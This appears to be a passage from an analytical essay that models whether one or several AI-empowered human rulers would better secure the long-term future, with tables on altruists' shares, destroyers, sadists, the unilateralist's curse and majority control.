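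But equals can also talk one another out of generosity. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, told the New York Times that he had encouraged about a dozen signers of the Giving Pledge to go back on it, and that most of those he had spoken to at least regretted signing. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he also warned Elon Musk that his fortune might go to left-wing charities chosen by Bill Gates. The pledge attracted 96 signers in its first two years, when joining was fashionable among billionaires, but it had listed four for 2026 with less than a month of the year left. Spokespeople for the pledge say it has changed norms of generosity. Both the early enthusiasm and the retreat suggest that very rich people watch what others like them are doing.

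Influence of this kind would also make rulers more alike. Suppose five rulers, each with the usual 10% chance of being an altruist and 10% chance of being a rival, talk until they all agree. If they are equally likely to settle on any member's original view, the chance that they all become altruists is 10%, so having five rulers is no better than having one. If an altruist always wins the argument when there is one in the group, the chance is 41%. Without any discussion, altruists could expect 34% of the distant galaxies. So debate helps altruists in this example only if their views are persuasive enough to win nearly every time. Rulers who kept disagreeing would preserve more of the benefit of having several rulers, as long as none of them started a war over the disagreement.

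## The chance of a cruel or destructive ruler

A larger group of rulers is more likely to include someone who would start a war, which could ruin the future for all the others. If one person in a hundred would be monstrous with that much power, a lone ruler has a 1% chance of being monstrous, and a group of five independent rulers has a 4.9% chance of including someone who is. How much this added risk matters depends on what one monstrous ruler could do to the rest. A larger group is also more likely to include an altruist, and if one person in ten is an altruist, five independent rulers have a 41% chance of including one.

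### Adding destroyers to the auction

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought adds a fourth type of ruler to the auction model, the destroyer, who would wreck most of the value of the future if they could. The model assumes that every destroyer can, so a single one reduces the value of the future to zero.

Let d be the chance that a given ruler is a destroyer. The chance that a given ruler is easily satisfied is then 1 − p − q − d. Altruists gain something only if the group contains no destroyer and at least one ruler who wants distant galaxies. The chance of having no destroyer is (1 − d)^N. From this we subtract the chance that all the rulers are easily satisfied, (1 − p − q − d)^N, because then nobody bids. In the remaining cases, altruists win p/(p + q) of the galaxies on average, as before. Their expected share is therefore

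p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

This formula follows from the assumptions in Forethought's essay, but the essay doesn't include it. The table uses p = q = 0.1 and d = 0.01.

| Number of rulers | Chance of no destroyer | Altruists' expected share | The same without destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 95% | 32% | 34% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 45% |
| 14 | 87% | 42% | 48% |
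| 50 | 61% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 18% | 50% |

The best number of rulers is about 14. In much larger groups, somebody almost certainly wants the distant galaxies already, so adding another ruler does little except cut the expected share by about 1%.

Going from one ruler to two raises altruists' expected share whenever easily satisfied people are more common than destroyers. Adding the second ruler helps if the first is easily satisfied and the second wants distant galaxies, and hurts if the first wants distant galaxies and the second is a destroyer. The two cases are otherwise the same, so only the relative numbers of easily satisfied people and destroyers matter. Even if destroyers were as common as altruists, at one in ten people each, five rulers would give altruists an expected share of 21%, about twice what one ruler would.

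This result is so favourable partly because the model gives a score of zero both to a destroyed universe and to a future in which an easily satisfied ruler leaves space empty. But these two futures differ for the people on Earth. If every ruler except a destroyer would let them live well, their chance of living well falls from 99% with one ruler to 95% with five, and the extra rulers bring them no offsetting benefit.

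Forethought's self-described wild guess is that d is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with each tenfold step equally likely. It uses this guess to estimate that adding rulers stops helping at about 10,000. That number depends only weakly on d. If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 5,500 rulers for the highest value of d and about 50,000 for the lowest, so making destroyers ten thousand times rarer raises the number only ninefold.

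Even if 1 in 10,000 people were destroyers, five rulers chosen at random would have only a 0.05% chance of including one. The 1% in the table could still be right if destroyers were a hundred times as likely as other people to gain power.

### When one ruler could ruin everything

One ruler among several needs a special kind of weapon to destroy what the others own. Forethought's most extreme example is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, someone might be able to start a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A ruler might do this on purpose, or might threaten it to extract concessions and then have to choose whether to carry out the threat. A less exotic danger is that a ruler who loves expansion for its own sake might start a wasteful race for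 space.

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one ruler could do this much damage alone. The most plausible way would be to act secretly in a distant part of space until it was too late for anyone to intervene. But the other rulers would probably foresee the danger, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments. If there is only a one in ten chance that such weapons are possible, and destroyers harm nobody else without them, the best number of rulers in the example rises from 14 to about 25.

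A sole ruler could destroy everything without a special weapon, because the ruler's AI already controls everything. Dividing power among several rulers makes total ruin more likely if any one of them could destroy the universe alone, and much less likely if none could. In the second case, if each of five rulers independently has a 1% chance of being a destroyer, the chance that all five are is 1 in 10 billion.

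Well-meaning rulers could also cause a disaster by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but decide separately whether to take a risky step. The step happens if even one member overestimates its value badly enough. In one example, the step does harm equal to the typical error in people's estimates of its value. One person would go ahead 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

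Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Five altruists with equally powerful AI might run a similar risk with a physics experiment. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position demand stronger evidence before acting, and raise that standard as the number of people who could act increases. They can do this without talking to one another if each recognises the situation, estimates how many others could act, and asks whether the step would still look worthwhile if everyone else had judged it a mistake.

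Davidson adds that human rulers might blunder, for instance by mishandling a threat. He thinks a ruler who followed a capable AI's advice could avoid such mistakes as well as the AI would. Five rulers would need this advice more than a lone ruler would, because a lone ruler has nobody to threaten.

### A sadist with a fifth of the galaxies

A sadist takes pleasure in other people's pain, so has no reason to destroy the universe. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point to signs of sadism in some of the worst dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 assassination plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, had the film shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for such traits in leaders who did great harm. They also regard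 cruelty as a matter of degree, and say that mild forms are common but very few people enjoy watching torture.

Davidson sees sadism and revenge as reasons a takeover by a person could be worse than one by AI. Being rich and secure would not rid a ruler of either motive. Advanced technology could make the harm such a ruler does far worse. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AI, has copied his mind into a computer to live for ever, and rules alone with nobody left to restrain him.

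If the same person were one of five rulers with equal protected shares, he would have about 4 billion galaxies, and the other 16 billion would be safe from him. Someone assigned at random to one of the five territories would still have a 1% chance of living under a sadist, the same as if there were only one ruler. But some of the sadist's subjects might escape, or another ruler might pay for their release. Paying would be risky, because it would give the sadist a reason to create more victims and sell their freedom too.

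Cruelty, like selfishness, can be satiable. Suppose each ruler has a 1% chance of being a sadist. If sadists have a linear desire for victims, each would use their whole share of space to create them, so sadists would use 1% of the galaxies on average, however many rulers divided the galaxies equally. If a million victims would satisfy each sadist, a lone ruler would torment 10,000 people on average and five rulers would torment 50,000, because each sadist's share would be large enough for all the victims they wanted. Protected shares therefore limit the damage from a sadist who wants everything, but not from one who wants only a small part of what they own.

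### Outvoting the worst member

A group could do better by keeping joint control of one AI that acts only with majority approval. The next table assumes that each ruler independently has a 1% chance of being intent on destruction, and that a ruler with a protected share can destroy only that share.

| Number of rulers | Chance of total ruin if any ruler can cause it | Average share ruined with protected shares | Chance of total ruin if it needs a majority |
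|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% | 0.001% |

Averaging people's wishes would work in much the same way. Suppose kindness follows a bell curve, and anyone at least three standard deviations below the mean would be a terrible ruler. About one person in 740 is that bad, and about one group of five in 150 includes someone who is. But the average kindness of five independent people would fall that low in only about one group in 100 billion. No real trait follows a bell curve that exactly, but the more typical members would still have much more influence over a group that acts together than over one where the most extreme member can act alone.

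*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* likewise argues that well-meaning people who could each take a risky step would do far better to decide by majority vote. Voting helps them because their mistakes tend to cancel out, but it helps against a sadist only if the others object. An AI that averaged the strength of five rulers' wishes would follow the sadist's if the other four didn't care what happened to the victims. Even mild disapproval from those four could be enough to prevent the cruelty, as long as the sadist couldn't exaggerate how strongly they wanted it.

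Outvoting a cruel ruler also depends on the rulers being different. If there is a 50% chance that all five are alike, the chance of a cruel majority is about 0.5%, which is still half the risk with one ruler.

The most serious weakness is that the group may not last. Althaus and Baumann note that Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends. If a group of five has a 4.9% chance of including a cruel member, and that member has a chance x of getting rid of the other four, the chance of ending up under one cruel ruler is 4.9% times x. If x is more than about a fifth, this exceeds the 1% chance that a single ruler would be cruel from the start. Joint control is therefore safer only if one member can't easily seize the AI from the rest.

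The other rulers might not know whom to watch. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be good at hiding what they are like, and observe that many dictators successfully posed as selfless visionaries. They suggest asking people who have known the person for a long time, because questionnaires are easy to cheat on. Rulers who had worked together for years could assess one another this way, though they might be too alike to object to what they found.

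### Preventing suffering or achieving great good

Forethought's scale has no values below zero. Someone who cares about suffering would rate a galaxy full of torture as much worse than an empty one, and so might disagree with someone who hopes for as much good as possible about whether one ruler is better than five.

Suppose 10% of people are altruists, 10% are rivals who cause no suffering, 1% are sadists who value each additional victim as much as the last, and nobody can destroy the universe. In the auction, easily satisfied rulers leave distant galaxies to the sadists as readily as to the altruists.

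| Arrangement | Altruists' expected share | Expected share used for cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% | 1% |
| Five, with equal protected shares and no trade | 10% | 1% |
| Five, with an auction | 33% | 3.3% |
| Five, with an auction and a majority that bans cruelty | 34% | 0.001% or less |

Moving from one ruler to five with an auction multiplies both expected flourishing and expected suffering by 3.3. Someone who thinks a galaxy of suffering is less than ten times as bad as a galaxy of flourishing is good will therefore prefer five rulers. Anyone who gives suffering more weight than that will expect the future to be bad on balance either way, and will prefer one ruler because one is likely to use less of space. The threshold is ten because altruists are ten times as common as sadists in this example, and it doesn't depend on the number of rulers.

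Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are probably more willing than others to make threats. If, under five rulers, carrying out threats diverted another 1% of all resources to causing suffering, the line would fall from ten to about seven.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers whether the future could still be mostly great if people used a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats. It finds this likely on only one kind of moral view, where value is capped after bad is subtracted from good, and bad things don't count for much more than good ones. If good and bad are instead capped separately at equal size, the future would probably reach both limits and be worth nothing overall. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth giving up a lot for.

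People who want to prevent suffering may also disagree about protected shares. Five rulers are more likely than one to include a sadist, so someone who wants no torture at all would choose one ruler. Someone who most fears a universe devoted entirely to torture would choose five, because that would require all five to be sadists.

A majority ban on cruelty would make five rulers better than one for nearly all these people, if the rulers could enforce it in every galaxy. But the majority could use the same power to block an altruist's plans. Someone concerned only with suffering would accept that risk. Someone hoping for great good would do better with a single ruler if the majority blocked altruists more than about 70% of the time, because altruists' expected share would then fall below the 10% expected under one ruler.
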